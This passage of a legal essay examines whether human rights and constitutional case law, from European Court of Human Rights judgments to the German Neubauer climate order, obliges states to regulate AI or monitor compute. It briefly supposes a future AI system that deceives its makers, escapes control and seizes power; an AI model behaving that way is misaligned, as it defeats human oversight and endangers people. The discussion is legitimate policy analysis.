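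*Öneryıldız* gives less support to a duty with no threshold at all, because the Court also found that the authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk to people living near the tip. But the Court interpreted "immediate" generously, since almost two years passed between the experts' report and the explosion. It reasoned that the risk had existed long before the report and could only have grown while the tip went on operating in the same way. A risk can thus be immediate because everything needed for a disaster is already in place, even if nobody can predict the date. A finished AI model with a dangerous capability, stored on badly secured computers, would fit this description better than a model that some company might build in five years.

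### From mudslides to toxic waste

Four years later, in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights applied the duty to a natural hazard. Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus, lies on two rivers prone to mudslides, according to the UN Environment Programme's summary of the case. According to the judgment, a mudflow seriously damaged a dam there in August 1999. Ten days later the director of a state institute that monitored mountain hazards called for emergency repairs and an early warning system.

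Mudslides struck the town in July 2000. Caucasian Knot's *European Court obliges Russia to pay for consequences of mudslide in Kabardino-Balkaria* (2008) puts the death toll at eight, or twenty-seven by the applicants' count, and reports that the Court blamed the authorities for failing to warn the population and organise an evacuation. The case summary *Budayeva and Others v Russia* notes that Russia lost despite a broad margin of appreciation. There is good reason to give a state more discretion over mudslides than over factories, since governments cannot control the weather. AI development should be treated like factories, because companies carry it out and governments can regulate how they do it.

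The Court returned to man-made hazards in *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), which concerned a reservoir close to people's homes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) is the fullest argument so far that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI. It cites *Kolyadenko* and *Öneryıldız* as proof that the duty covers dangerous activities whose threat to life has yet to materialise. The paper is right that the duty begins before harm occurs. But the applicants in both cases went to court after a disaster, and the explosion in *Öneryıldız* and the flood in *Kolyadenko* showed that the danger had been real. Nobody has yet won such a case over an unregulated technology that has harmed no one.

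Precaution entered the case law through Article 8, in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which concerned a gold-processing plant that used cyanide. According to Druzin and colleagues, the Court invoked the precautionary principle to support its finding that Romania had violated the right to private and family life, because the authorities had neither seriously evaluated the industrial risks nor informed the public. The principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. *Tătar* supports a duty to investigate and inform, but using it to interpret Article 2 requires further argument because the case was not decided under the right to life.

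The European Court of Human Rights has since taken that step in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). The case concerned the *Terra dei Fuochi* (Land of Fires), an area of ninety municipalities and some 2.9 million people near Naples and Caserta. For decades criminal groups, companies and private individuals had dumped, buried and burned waste there, much of it hazardous. The authorities had known about the practice since at least 1988. In 1997 an informer told a parliamentary commission that large quantities of hazardous waste were buried there, and the state kept his testimony secret until 2013. A 2004 paper in *The Lancet Oncology* found rising cancer mortality in part of the area and called for an urgent investigation of the link with illegal dumping.

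Italy cited many measures in its defence, including soil tests, cancer registries, patrols, drones and criminal prosecutions, although a court had discontinued one of those prosecutions because the time limit had expired. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless unanimously found that Italy had violated Article 2, according to its press release on the judgment, *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping put Terra dei Fuochi* (2025). The Court gave Italy two years from April 2025, when the judgment became final, to put general measures in place, including a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform.

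The Court's holding on risk and uncertainty is the most useful part of *Cannavacciuolo* for AI. The Court's Registry, in a summary that does not bind the judges, describes the danger from the continuing pollution as a "sufficiently serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent risk". According to the same summary, the state had a duty to protect residents even though scientists were not certain exactly how the pollution might harm a particular applicant. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *In the Land of Fires, Italy has violated the right to life* adds that the judges reached this conclusion partly in light of the precautionary principle and considered the risk imminent for anyone living in the ninety municipalities.

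This is a real relaxation, because a resident did not have to prove that buried waste had caused a particular tumour. Strasbourg Observers singles out the judgment's risk-based approach to causation. But the risk still had to be imminent and ascertainable, and the uncertainty was limited. As the University of Padova Human Rights Centre points out, Italy accepted that dioxin and heavy metals can cause fatal disease and disputed only whether this mattered for some of the applicants. Scientists knew that the poison was in the ground and what it does, but not whom it would make ill. Someone who fears that people will lose control of a future AI system is uncertain about much more, including whether the danger will ever exist.

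*Cannavacciuolo* is a closer precedent for the misuse of AI. Criminals caused the harm through activity that the state had not licensed, but Italy was still responsible for its weak response. If criminals were already using AI models to develop pathogens, a government could not excuse itself by saying that it had never authorised them.

### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, go further than any of these judgments by arguing that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

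Druzin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of risk. Researchers agree that the first kind exists. They accept that the second is possible but cannot say how likely it is, and they disagree about whether the third poses any threat at all. Druzin and colleagues put extinction by AI in the third group. Their main fear is that people will build a system more intelligent than themselves, with goals that conflict with human interests, and be unable to stop it. They warn that, unlike with climate change, there may be only one chance to get this right. Because they concede that the danger is unproven, they need a legal rule that applies without proof.

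The precautionary principle holds that states must regulate dangerous technology before harm occurs. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. States have since written precaution into treaties on the climate, the sea, biodiversity, chemicals and biotechnology. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it has become a general principle of international law, which binds states even without a treaty and applies beyond the environment. They add that the drafters of the early environmental declarations wanted above all to protect human beings, so it would be odd to refuse people the same protection from AI. They also argue that the alarm among leading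 AI researchers is enough to meet the Rio threshold of a serious or irreversible threat.

They then turn to human rights law, partly because human rights courts and committees already hear complaints about the right to life, whereas it would be hard to find an international court with jurisdiction to apply a free-standing principle of precaution to AI.

Supporters of this view rely mainly on General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee's 2019 interpretation of the right to life. The Committee monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that most states have joined. It said that governments must respond with due diligence to "reasonably foreseeable threats" that can lead to loss of life, and that a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. It also endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental degradation, climate change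 and unsustainable development. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, said that states have to deal with the causes of a violation because they cannot intervene at the last minute.

Extending the duty to AI depends on the idea that courts should interpret rights so that they protect people in practice. A right to life that applied only to proven or imminent dangers would be useless against an irreversible disaster. Druzin and colleagues infer that the duty must include precaution wherever a threat to life is large and grave but uncertain. They also see no reason why the threat must come from a human. A mudslide triggered the duty in *Budayeva*, so an AI system that has escaped control can trigger it too.

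The article bases the content of the duty on the Strasbourg cases on dangerous activities. States would have to keep assessing the risks of AI, create a legal and administrative framework, and regulate licensing, operation and supervision, whether the developer is public or private. After a disaster short of extinction, they would also have to investigate and prosecute the people responsible. The article leaves open what specific form the regulation should take and invites further work on the question.

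The argument is weakest where it moves from General Comment 36 to AI. The comment is an authoritative interpretation but does not bind states as a treaty does, and its passage on precaution is about the environment. "Reasonably foreseeable" is also narrower than "conceivable". Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) as evidence that a threat need not be imminent, because the Committee considered threats to life from a rise in sea level ten to fifteen years ahead. The case suggests that a distant threat can be relevant but not enough. The islanders who brought the complaint won on other rights, but the Committee did not find a violation of their right to life, in part because Australia still had time to act.

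The argument also depends less on precaution than the length of the article's discussion suggests. Once a court accepted that AI development is a dangerous activity, it could rely directly on *Öneryıldız* for the duty to regulate. It would need precaution only to decide whether an activity counts as dangerous while experts still disagree.

### How far precaution reaches beyond the environment

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the authorities against them, though mostly in footnotes. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which then heard appeals in trade disputes, said that the precautionary principle still lacked an authoritative formulation, at least outside international environmental law. A WTO panel added in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst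 argued in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment.

The law has developed since these statements. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, and in 2024 the tribunal held that states must apply it to greenhouse gas emissions that pollute the sea. But both opinions concerned the environment, so they strengthen the principle without extending it to other fields.

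EU law gives this view more support. The EU's General Court has held that the precautionary principle applies to health and consumer safety as well as the environment, in all areas of EU action. Someone defending an EU rule on AI could rely on this without having to prove that the principle is customary international law. An AI-designed pathogen would be the easiest danger to bring under the principle, because it threatens public health in the ordinary sense. Loss of control over AI fits less easily, though a court could hardly refuse to treat mass death as a health risk because a machine had caused it.

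It can be argued that precaution is a general principle of international law, but the question is unsettled, and no court has applied the principle to catastrophic AI risk. A government in the EU would have a much stronger legal basis for precaution, at least for measures that protect health.

### Whether precaution requires action or permits it

Even where precaution applies, lawyers disagree about its legal effect. Druzin and colleagues distinguish a strong reading, under which precaution requires states to act, from a weak one, under which it only justifies action they choose to take.

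Some authority supports the strong reading. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote that precaution could be an obligation to act without conclusive evidence of harm. In 2011 the law of the sea chamber linked precaution to the duty of due diligence, which applies when the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a case about electronic cigarettes, the EU's Court of Justice held that the legislature had to act once it knew of serious scientific information alleging potential health risks from a relatively new product.

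An even stricter version would reverse the burden of proof, so that a company could not proceed until it had shown its product was safe. The International Court of Justice declined to read precaution this way in 2010, when Argentina complained about pulp mills on the River Uruguay. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal lacks enough international support. They still recommend it for AI, because developers know most about their own systems, and would keep AI products off the market until the potential harms are fully understood.

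That standard is hard to defend because nobody fully understands the effects of any important technology before people use it. It also resembles the demand that the state disprove a disaster, which the German judges rejected in the collider case. The strong reading is more realistic if it requires the state to investigate plausible warnings and respond to the results.

The weak reading has firmer support. In a dispute over France's ban on asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2001 that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that precaution justifies objective, non-discriminatory restrictions when studies are inconclusive but real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises. Authorities need not wait until the seriousness of the risk is fully apparent.

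A government defending a monitoring law needs only the weak reading, because it has already chosen to act. On that reading, expert disagreement about AI would not automatically count against the law. Someone who complains that the state has done nothing needs the strong reading, and must therefore defend the most contested part of the argument.

The cases behind the weak reading are mostly about trade, where a state wanted to restrict a product that a business wanted to sell. A cloud company that complains about the cost of checking its customers is in a similar position, but a customer who objects to an official reading her files is relying on privacy, not on a freedom to trade. Precaution can help the government show that the danger is worth guarding against, but these cases give little guidance on how far it may intrude on private life to do so.

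### Whether a rubbish tip is a fair model for AI

Critics of the broader view can fairly say that the danger at a rubbish tip is much easier to understand and prevent than the danger from AI. Chemists knew how methane forms and when it explodes. The experts at Ümraniye could inspect the site, see the houses and identify the missing equipment. Turkish regulations already prescribed the remedy, and the Court could see that it was affordable. AI researchers disagree about how a loss of control would happen and which precautions would prevent it, so a court that found a state in breach would have trouble naming a precaution comparable to gas vents at a rubbish tip.

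The difference is important when a complaint alleges that a state failed to act. In *Öneryıldız*, the judges accepted that states have wide discretion in difficult social and technical matters. They overrode the Turkish government's choices only because it had the power to take an obvious and affordable measure. Without such a measure, a court would probably leave the choice to the government.

But the framework duty extends to hazards unlike methane. The European Court of Human Rights told states to match their rules to the level of *potential* risk. It also required procedures for discovering faults, which are most useful when regulators do not yet know where the faults are. Supporters can therefore concede that nobody knows which safeguard would work for AI as vents do for methane, and still insist that states inspect AI development.

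The comparison also depends on which danger is meant. A model that gives step-by-step help with a known pathogen adds to a physical hazard that scientists understand well, and a tester can check whether it gives that help. This is reasonably close to a rubbish tip with no gas extraction. A future system that might deceive its makers and seize power is much less like the tip. The Strasbourg cases offer the least support where the danger is extinction, the outcome that most concerns Druzin and colleagues.

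It is also not clear that states have left AI unregulated. Druzin and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for not directly confronting the risk of extinction. They note that it requires some systems to have a means of safe deactivation, but doubt that this would always work. A complainant in Europe would therefore be arguing that the existing rules are inadequate. *Öneryıldız* suggests that such a case is possible, since Turkey had rules too. The complainant would do best to look for evidence like that at Ümraniye, where the judges found that the authorities had received a specific warning and had the power to take a precaution.

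### The cost of precaution

Some opponents object to precaution itself, whatever its legal status. John McGinnis, an American law professor whose work Druzin and colleagues discuss, sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, while experts have reached no consensus that the risk exists. In his view, any harm is remote and should count for less because it is unlikely, and regulators should wait until they know more.

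Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made a similar case in 2019 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. They warned that precautionary rules would limit innovation and discourage people from adopting AI, harming economic growth, competitiveness and social progress. They accepted some regulation, but argued that exaggerated fears lead governments to put up unnecessary barriers when existing laws or more nuanced rules would be enough.

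Both objections draw on a wider criticism that the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that almost every course of action carries some risk, including regulation. A principle that forbids risky choices therefore forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, and gives no guidance.

Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein made an exception for cases like this, in which people face a potential catastrophe to which nobody can assign a probability. He proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators may keep a large margin of safety and need less evidence that the harm is probable. He asked them to choose the least costly means of reaching their goal, but not to show that a rule's benefits exceed its costs. The Rio Declaration likewise refers to "cost-effective" measures, and cost-effectiveness is a different test from weighing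 costs against benefits.

This is a reply to critics who cite Sunstein against any precaution for AI, but it is not conclusive, because his principle is advice to regulators, not a rule of law, and its condition is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues themselves begin with a survey in which AI researchers give numerical estimates of the danger. If those estimates are meaningful, a regulator could try to weigh costs and benefits in the usual way. If they are little better than guesses, Sunstein's exception applies, but the case for calling the threat "reasonably foreseeable" becomes weaker.

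The benefits of AI development may include saved lives as well as profits. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, has encouraged states to use AI to protect the right to life, for example by containing outbreaks of disease. If strict licensing delayed a vaccine by several years, the people who died in the meantime would also have a claim to consideration under the same article of the Convention.

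McGinnis's advice to wait works for mistakes that people can correct, but fails for a disaster that leaves no regulator to apply the lesson. Vanuatu's ambassador made this point in the 1991 climate negotiations, when the evidence on warming was thinner than today: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Waiting also does not produce knowledge by itself, since developers hold much of the relevant information and may have no reason to share it. The objections about lost benefits therefore count most heavily against a ban on new models until someone has proved them safe, and much less against a duty to report a large training run. Reporting would be a small burden on developers and would give regulators some of the knowledge that McGinnis wants them to have before they do anything more.

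## The view that today's inaction burdens future freedom

Climate litigation has produced an argument that early action protects freedom as well as life. If a state does too little about a growing danger, it may have to restrict people's liberty far more severely later, and they may be able to object now. Applied to AI, this argument might persuade people who care more about privacy than about remote disasters. Someone who dislikes identity checks might still accept them if they reduced the chance of a much harsher law in ten years.

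The argument comes from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), usually called *Neubauer* after one of the complainants. The order concerned the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019, which required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030 and set how much each sector of the economy could emit until then. The Act aimed at greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050 but left the government to set the figures for the years after 2030 by ordinance in 2025.

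The complainants, some of them minors, thought the Act far too lenient. They relied mainly on the state's duties to protect life, health and property. Only one of the four complaints expressly argued that later climate measures would restrict the complainants' freedom in general, but this argument succeeded. The judges applied it to other complaints because they consider every fundamental right that the subject of a case raises.

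### Why the claim under the duty to protect failed

The court accepted that the duty to protect life covers climate change, which can kill people through heatwaves, floods and hurricanes. The duty can extend to future generations, although people not yet born hold no enforceable rights. Germany produces just under 2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and cannot stop global warming alone, but the court held that this does not release it from the duty.

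The complainants lost at the next step because the court applied the same lenient standard that it later used for secret software flaws. The court gave two examples of what would fall short, neither of which described Germany's conduct. A strategy that reduced emissions without aiming at neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable. Letting climate change run its course and relying only on adaptation, such as flood defences, would be completely inadequate.

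Adaptation also helped the government with the rest of the claim. The complainants wanted parliament to aim for a maximum of 1.5°C of warming, while the Act adopted the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C. The judges replied that scientists can compare the effects of two limits but cannot tell a society which one it must choose. Even if the permitted emissions led to 2°C, German cities and towns could adapt by keeping channels open for fresh air and no longer building on land that floods. The court therefore could not find that people's lives and health would lack the protection the constitution requires. Two studies predicted that Germany's existing measures would cut emissions by only 51% or 52.2% by 2030, but the government still had time to make up the shortfall.

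Some complainants also claimed a right to an "ecological minimum standard of living". The court cited its own order on the CERN collider and said that existing rights already protect people against environmental damage "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions". It found no breach because Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and set specific targets.

A government with an AI statute, a regulator and some international commitments could give much the same answer to a complaint that it had done too little about AI. It could add that it was preparing for the consequences, for example by storing vaccines or making hospitals less dependent on the internet. Such preparations would be a weaker answer to loss of control over AI, because nobody knows what a society would have to adapt to.

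### Why the claim about future freedom succeeded

The court's reasoning on freedom starts from the fact that almost everything people do releases carbon dioxide (CO2), directly or indirectly. The German constitution protects their freedom to do these things, if only through the general freedom of action in Article 2(1) of the Basic Law. CO2 stays in the atmosphere, and no one knows how to remove it on a large scale, so any given limit on warming fixes the total that the world can still emit.

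Under Article 20a of the Basic Law, the state must protect the natural environment on which life depends, partly for future generations. The court read this as a duty to stop global warming. It treated the Paris goal as the legal limit because parliament had written it into the Act. As the remaining CO2 budget shrinks, climate protection gains weight against the freedom of people whose activities emit it. Restrictions that would be unreasonable today may then become lawful, or even constitutionally required.

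The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated that the world could emit 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of CO2 from 2018 onwards and still have a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. For the same chance of staying within 2°C, it could emit 1,170 gigatonnes. A council of experts that advises the German government on the environment then calculated a national budget. It chose a limit of 1.75°C and gave Germany a share that matched its 1.1% of the world's population, which allowed the country to emit another 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020.

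The Act allowed about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2030. CO2 makes up around 88% of German emissions, so the court counted just over 6 gigatonnes against the CO2 budget. That would leave less than 1 gigatonne for all the years after 2030, which would last barely a year at the rate Germany would still be emitting in 2031. The calculation even left out land use and Germany's share of international aviation and shipping.

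The complainants called the result an "emergency stop". How much freedom people would lose depends on how much time they have to prepare. A ban on vehicles that emit CO2 restricts them much less if clean transport is already available. New transport, heating and industrial systems take a long time to build, so generous emission limits now would use up both the CO2 budget and the time needed to develop alternatives.

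The court called this an *advance interference-like effect* (*eingriffsähnliche Vorwirkung*). A law has this effect if it does not yet impose the restrictions people fear but already helps to determine, irreversibly and as a matter of law, how severe those restrictions will be. The state has to justify the law now, because a complaint might be futile by the time the restrictions arrive.

The Act was only just compatible with Article 20a. On the advisers' figures, the permitted emissions would use up nearly all of the budget, and those figures were too uncertain for a court to treat as an exact limit. But the Act was disproportionate, because one generation may not consume most of the budget while giving up little itself and leave the next with drastic cuts. Although the judges could not say how drastic the cuts would be, they held that parliament had to reduce the risk, and the Act contained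 too little about the period after 2030 to do so.

The remedy was modest given the order's bold reasoning. The judges unanimously left the emission limits up to 2030 in force. They gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set rules for how the targets would continue from 2031, early enough and in enough detail for people and businesses to adjust. In effect, the order required Germany to produce a better plan but did not itself require anyone to emit less.

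The argument protects only the people whom the future restrictions will bind. Complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal could not use it because German climate laws would not apply to them, even though warming threatened them more than it threatened most Germans. An AI version of the argument would likewise protect people from emergency laws against AI, and only indirectly from AI itself.

### How far the doctrine extends

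Minnerop, in *The ‘Advance Interference-Like Effect’ of Climate Targets*, writes that the order revolutionised the traditional concept of interference with fundamental rights. People usually complain about something the state is already doing to them, but these complainants objected to what a permissive law would lead the state to do later. According to *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, the court combined positive and negative duties to require a fair distribution of the effort over time. This helped the complainants because courts examine interferences more strictly than omissions. Their argument that the state was doing too little had failed, but they won once the judges saw the Act as a burden on their freedom.

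Some German scholars distrust this move. *Karlsruher Klimabeschluss*, a German commentary on the order, objects that the judges at least seem to turn a duty to protect into a defensive right. It also calls it surprising that the court found no violation of Article 20a, the central standard in the case, and asks what constitutional basis that leaves for the advance effect. A defender of the order could answer that a law may respect a limit and still distribute the burden of meeting it unfairly, but this answer assumes that a limit exists.

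The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding the regulation of greenhouse gas reduction pathways* (2022), a press release on a later order, describes eleven complaints, mostly from minors and young adults, that challenged the climate laws of individual German states or the lack of such laws. A chamber of the court declined to take up the complaints. It said that a law can have an advance interference-like effect only if a "roughly recognisable emissions budget" binds the legislature, and that no such budget existed for any individual state. Complainants must also generally challenge the whole framework of permitted emissions, because a single act or omission will rarely impose a disproportionate burden on future generations.

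The attempt to extend the doctrine beyond the environment has not gone well so far. Kirchhof (2022), in *Intertemporale Freiheitssicherung*, saw consequences for health insurance, long-term care and pensions, though no direct limit on public debt. In January 2026 the court declined to take up a complaint from a student who was paying into the state pension scheme without expecting equivalent benefits later. Verfassungsblog's *Keine intertemporale Freiheitssicherung für den Sozialstaat* ("No safeguarding of freedom over time for the welfare state", 2026) reads the decision as a clarification of the criteria from the 2021 *Neubauer* decision. The cost of pensions in an ageing society is easier to predict than the course of AI, so the student's failure suggests that it would be hard to apply *Neubauer* to emergency surveillance.

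Further climate rulings may change the doctrine again. At the court's request, Germany's council of climate experts, the Expertenrat für Klimafragen, gave its opinion on four more complaints in its *Stellungnahme des Expertenrats für Klimafragen zu den Verfassungsbeschwerden* (2025). The law firm Baumann Rechtsanwälte (2026) filed a further brief in one of them in May 2026, arguing that an amendment to the Act had weakened the procedure for correcting course when Germany misses its targets.

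### The Strasbourg climate judgments

The European Court of Human Rights based its climate duty on different grounds. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an association of older Swiss women and several individual members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global heating. Landmark Chambers' *Article 8 and climate change* explains that they relied on both the right to life (Article 2) and the right to private and family life (Article 8). The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) found violations of Article 8 and of the right of access to a court, but not of Article 2.

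*KlimaSeniorinnen* supports a positive obligation to act against a slow, global danger, but bases it on the right to respect for private and family life under Article 8. This makes the obligation easier to establish in one respect, because a complainant can rely on damage to her health and quality of life without showing that the danger threatens her life closely enough to engage Article 2. It also makes the case less useful to a government that wants to argue that the right to life compelled it to monitor AI developers. If the government relied on Article 8 instead, those being monitored could cite the same article to object to the state's interference.

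*Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025) shows what the duty can require when a state approves an activity in stages. Environmental organisations and individuals objected that Norway had licensed oil and gas exploration in 2016 without adequately assessing the effects on the climate. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025), the state must assess the environmental impact fully and early enough to matter, and must do so honestly and in line with the best scientific evidence it can obtain. The Court nevertheless found no violation of Article 8. Heri and Jamali (2025), in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, report that the decision was unanimous and that the Court also rejected claims based on discrimination, climate anxiety and Indigenous rights.

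Norway won partly because exploration comes before extraction. According to the Registry's summary of the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), nothing indicated that a deferred assessment was inherently insufficient, and people affected by climate risks from petroleum production could still effectively challenge a project's authorisation. The judgment became final in January 2026. The Court again did not rule on the right to life, finding it unnecessary to examine Article 2, according to *The ECHR's judgment in the case of Greenpeace Nordic*, a note by the Norwegian law firm BAHR. León Roubaud and Quaedvlieg, in *Greenpeace Nordic*, add that the Court left the authorities a wide margin of appreciation.

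AI development also has stages, and a state might compare training a model to exploring for oil and releasing it to extraction. It could then argue that it need not assess the danger before training because it can do so before release. This argument works only if the state has a later decision to make, as Norway did before anyone extracted oil. If a country lets developers release models without an official decision, postponing the assessment amounts to abandoning it. Training can also create a danger before release, since thieves may steal a finished model while its developer is still deciding whether to release it.

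*Greenpeace Nordic* is probably more useful as a precedent for AI than its outcome suggests, because a duty to investigate is easier for a court to apply than a duty to prevent a disaster. Judges can check whether officials considered the best available evidence without deciding which experts are right. A government could cite the judgment in support of measure (b), compulsory reporting, since officials cannot assess a training run they do not know about. But the judgment concerned harm from burning oil and gas, which scientists understand well, and the Court did not say the same duty applies to every new technology.

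### An argument from future freedom for AI

The *Neubauer* order deals only with greenhouse gases, so applying it to AI is an inference. That inference starts from the premises that governments will act if AI becomes plainly dangerous and that an unprepared government is likely to act more harshly than a prepared one.

Suppose a country neither checks who rents large amounts of computing power nor requires developers to report large training runs. Its intelligence service then learns that a terrorist group is using rented machines to adapt a model to design a pathogen, which it plans to release within weeks. The operational duty to protect life would now require the authorities to act, as it did before the attack in Beslan. Without records, they could not tell which of many thousands of customers to investigate. They might order every cloud company to hand over its customers' files, or shut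 down data centres until officials had examined what was running there. If companies had already verified their customers' identities, the authorities might need to inspect only a few accounts.

Delay could also do permanent damage. If a developer publishes a dangerous model, no one can recall every copy. A government that could once have dealt with a single company might then feel compelled to watch everyone who owns a computer powerful enough to run the model. Publication resembles a greenhouse gas emission in that it permanently leaves the government with fewer mild options.

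The German court's point about time to prepare applies here. Engineers might find ways for a cloud company to confirm how large a computation is, or that it does not involve certain kinds of work, without exposing the customer's data. They are unlikely to manage this during an emergency, and companies have little reason to pay for it until they know a law will require it. Early rules could therefore make later rules less intrusive, much as an early date for phasing out petrol engines encourages companies to build electric cars.

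The burdens also fall on different people. Very few people rent enough computing power to train a large model, so measures (a) and (b) would affect a small number of companies and researchers. An emergency law might affect almost everyone who uses a cloud service. On these assumptions, a parliament that left AI development unmonitored would spare a few people a small inconvenience but expose the general public to a serious intrusion later.

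A government could use this reasoning to defend a monitoring law. If a customer objects that an identity check infringes her privacy, the government could answer that the check also protects privacy, including hers, from harsher measures later. It would need to show only that reducing the chance of such measures is a legitimate reason for a mild one. It would not have to prove an advance interference-like effect in the strict German sense.

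### What carbon has that AI lacks

In climate law, a court can add up emissions because a tonne of CO2 has roughly the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. Each tonne also leaves less for everyone else to emit. Training runs cannot be added up this way, because a single dangerous model might cause a catastrophe that a thousand harmless ones may bring no closer. No constitution or statute limits the total amount of AI development a country may permit. Under the 2022 order, a German complaint about AI would probably fail for that reason alone.

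A budget for AI could be extremely rough. The IPCC said that uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could change the global carbon budget by 400 gigatonnes in either direction, when the entire budget for 1.5°C was 420. The Federal Constitutional Court still required parliament to take the estimates into account, because the true budget was as likely to be smaller as larger. But a budget for AI would need a quantity that development uses up, and a legal limit on that quantity. One candidate is the number of groups able to cause mass deaths with AI, which may grow and would be hard to reduce again. However, nobody can measure that number with any confidence, and no law sets a maximum.

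The future restrictions are also less certain than in *Neubauer*, where physics and the constitution together made severe limits on emissions a foreseeable consequence of using up the budget. Emergency surveillance of AI would follow only if a serious threat appeared and politicians chose that response. They might instead regulate a few laboratories or improve defences against disease. Kirchhof describes the doctrine as applying where a decision today will certainly lead to violations of rights later, and it is not certain that leaving computing power unmonitored would do so.

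The judges could also draw on the IPCC, which reviews climate research systematically, has procedures for quality control and states how confident it is in each finding. The complainants and the German government agreed that its estimates reflected current knowledge, although the government thought them too uncertain to support conclusions. AI does not yet have a scientific body whose estimates governments and their critics accept to that extent. A court would need evidence both that the danger from AI is growing and that mild monitoring now would make harsh monitoring later less likely. Even a consensus on the danger would not settle the second point, which is partly a prediction about how governments behave.

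Article 20a is another part of the reasoning that is hard to replace, because the Basic Law has no similar clause for dangerous technology in general. The court relied on the article when it said that restrictions would become legally necessary as the climate worsened. The article also requires parliament to consider mere indications of serious or irreversible environmental harm, if they are reliable enough. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), lists several further limits on climate legislation after *Neubauer*, including a duty to improve the law and a ban on weakening protection.

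A supporter of the AI argument could invoke the duty to protect life instead. The court said that unlimited climate change would conflict with that duty as well as with Article 20a. But the duty to protect life leaves parliament a wide choice of means, so it is much harder to show that the constitution will one day require a particular restriction. Parliament cannot easily solve this problem by writing a safety target into an AI statute. The Paris goal bound the legislature because the court saw it as parliament's own definition of what Article 20a requires. Without a similar constitutional clause for AI, a later majority could repeal the target.

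One part of *Neubauer* does not depend on the environmental clause. The court said that where a law accepts a risk of significant harm to fundamental rights, parliament may have to design it so that the risk is as small as possible. The court took this rule from its 1978 Kalkar decision, which predates Article 20a and concerned a dangerous technology, a nuclear reactor. The rule could apply to AI without an equivalent of the carbon budget, but it still requires a law that accepts the risk. A country that licenses powerful models would therefore be easier to challenge than one that has never legislated on AI, which may have no such law for a court to examine.

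Rules for AI must be updated more quickly than rules for climate change. In *Neubauer*, the court required parliament to set the size of future emission limits itself, or at least the main criteria for them, because public debate in parliament gives such decisions legitimacy. The court acknowledged that letting the government adjust the details can be better in fast-changing fields, but said this was no objection in a case about setting a long-term path. Keeping up with new developments is a large part of regulating AI. A threshold for reporting training runs might be out of date before parliament had finished debating it, so a court might let an agency set the number within limits that parliament had laid down.

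### How monitoring could burden future freedom

Opponents of monitoring can also appeal to future freedom, because a system for watching AI developers affects the people who will live with it later. The authority in charge acquires staff, databases and legal powers. A later government that wants to watch more people, or watch them for other reasons, will find it easier to amend an existing law than to pass a new one. The loss of privacy may also be irreversible, because once someone has copied a customer's data, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.

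Monitoring can expand even if every official acts in good faith. Suppose a law requires identity checks for anyone who rents more than a fixed amount of computing power. Because computing tends to become cheaper, a university department, and eventually a hobbyist, may be able to afford an amount that only a large company could afford when parliament passed the law. Unless parliament raises the threshold, the law will cover more and more people without another vote. If developers also learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, regulators will have a reason to lower the threshold, which would extend the law to even more people.

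This reversal is also an inference, and it has some of the same difficulties as the original. No constitutional rule makes the growth of a monitoring system inevitable, and parliament can abolish the system. A German court would therefore be unlikely to find that a reporting law has an advance interference-like effect because it might one day become something worse.

But opponents of monitoring need that doctrine less. A monitoring law restricts somebody as soon as it takes effect, so a customer or company can bring an ordinary complaint about an interference and cite the danger that monitoring will expand as a further reason against the law. Those who fear inaction have to persuade a court to treat the absence of a restriction as a restriction. Even if both fears were equally reasonable, the legal system would make it easier to act on the fear of monitoring.

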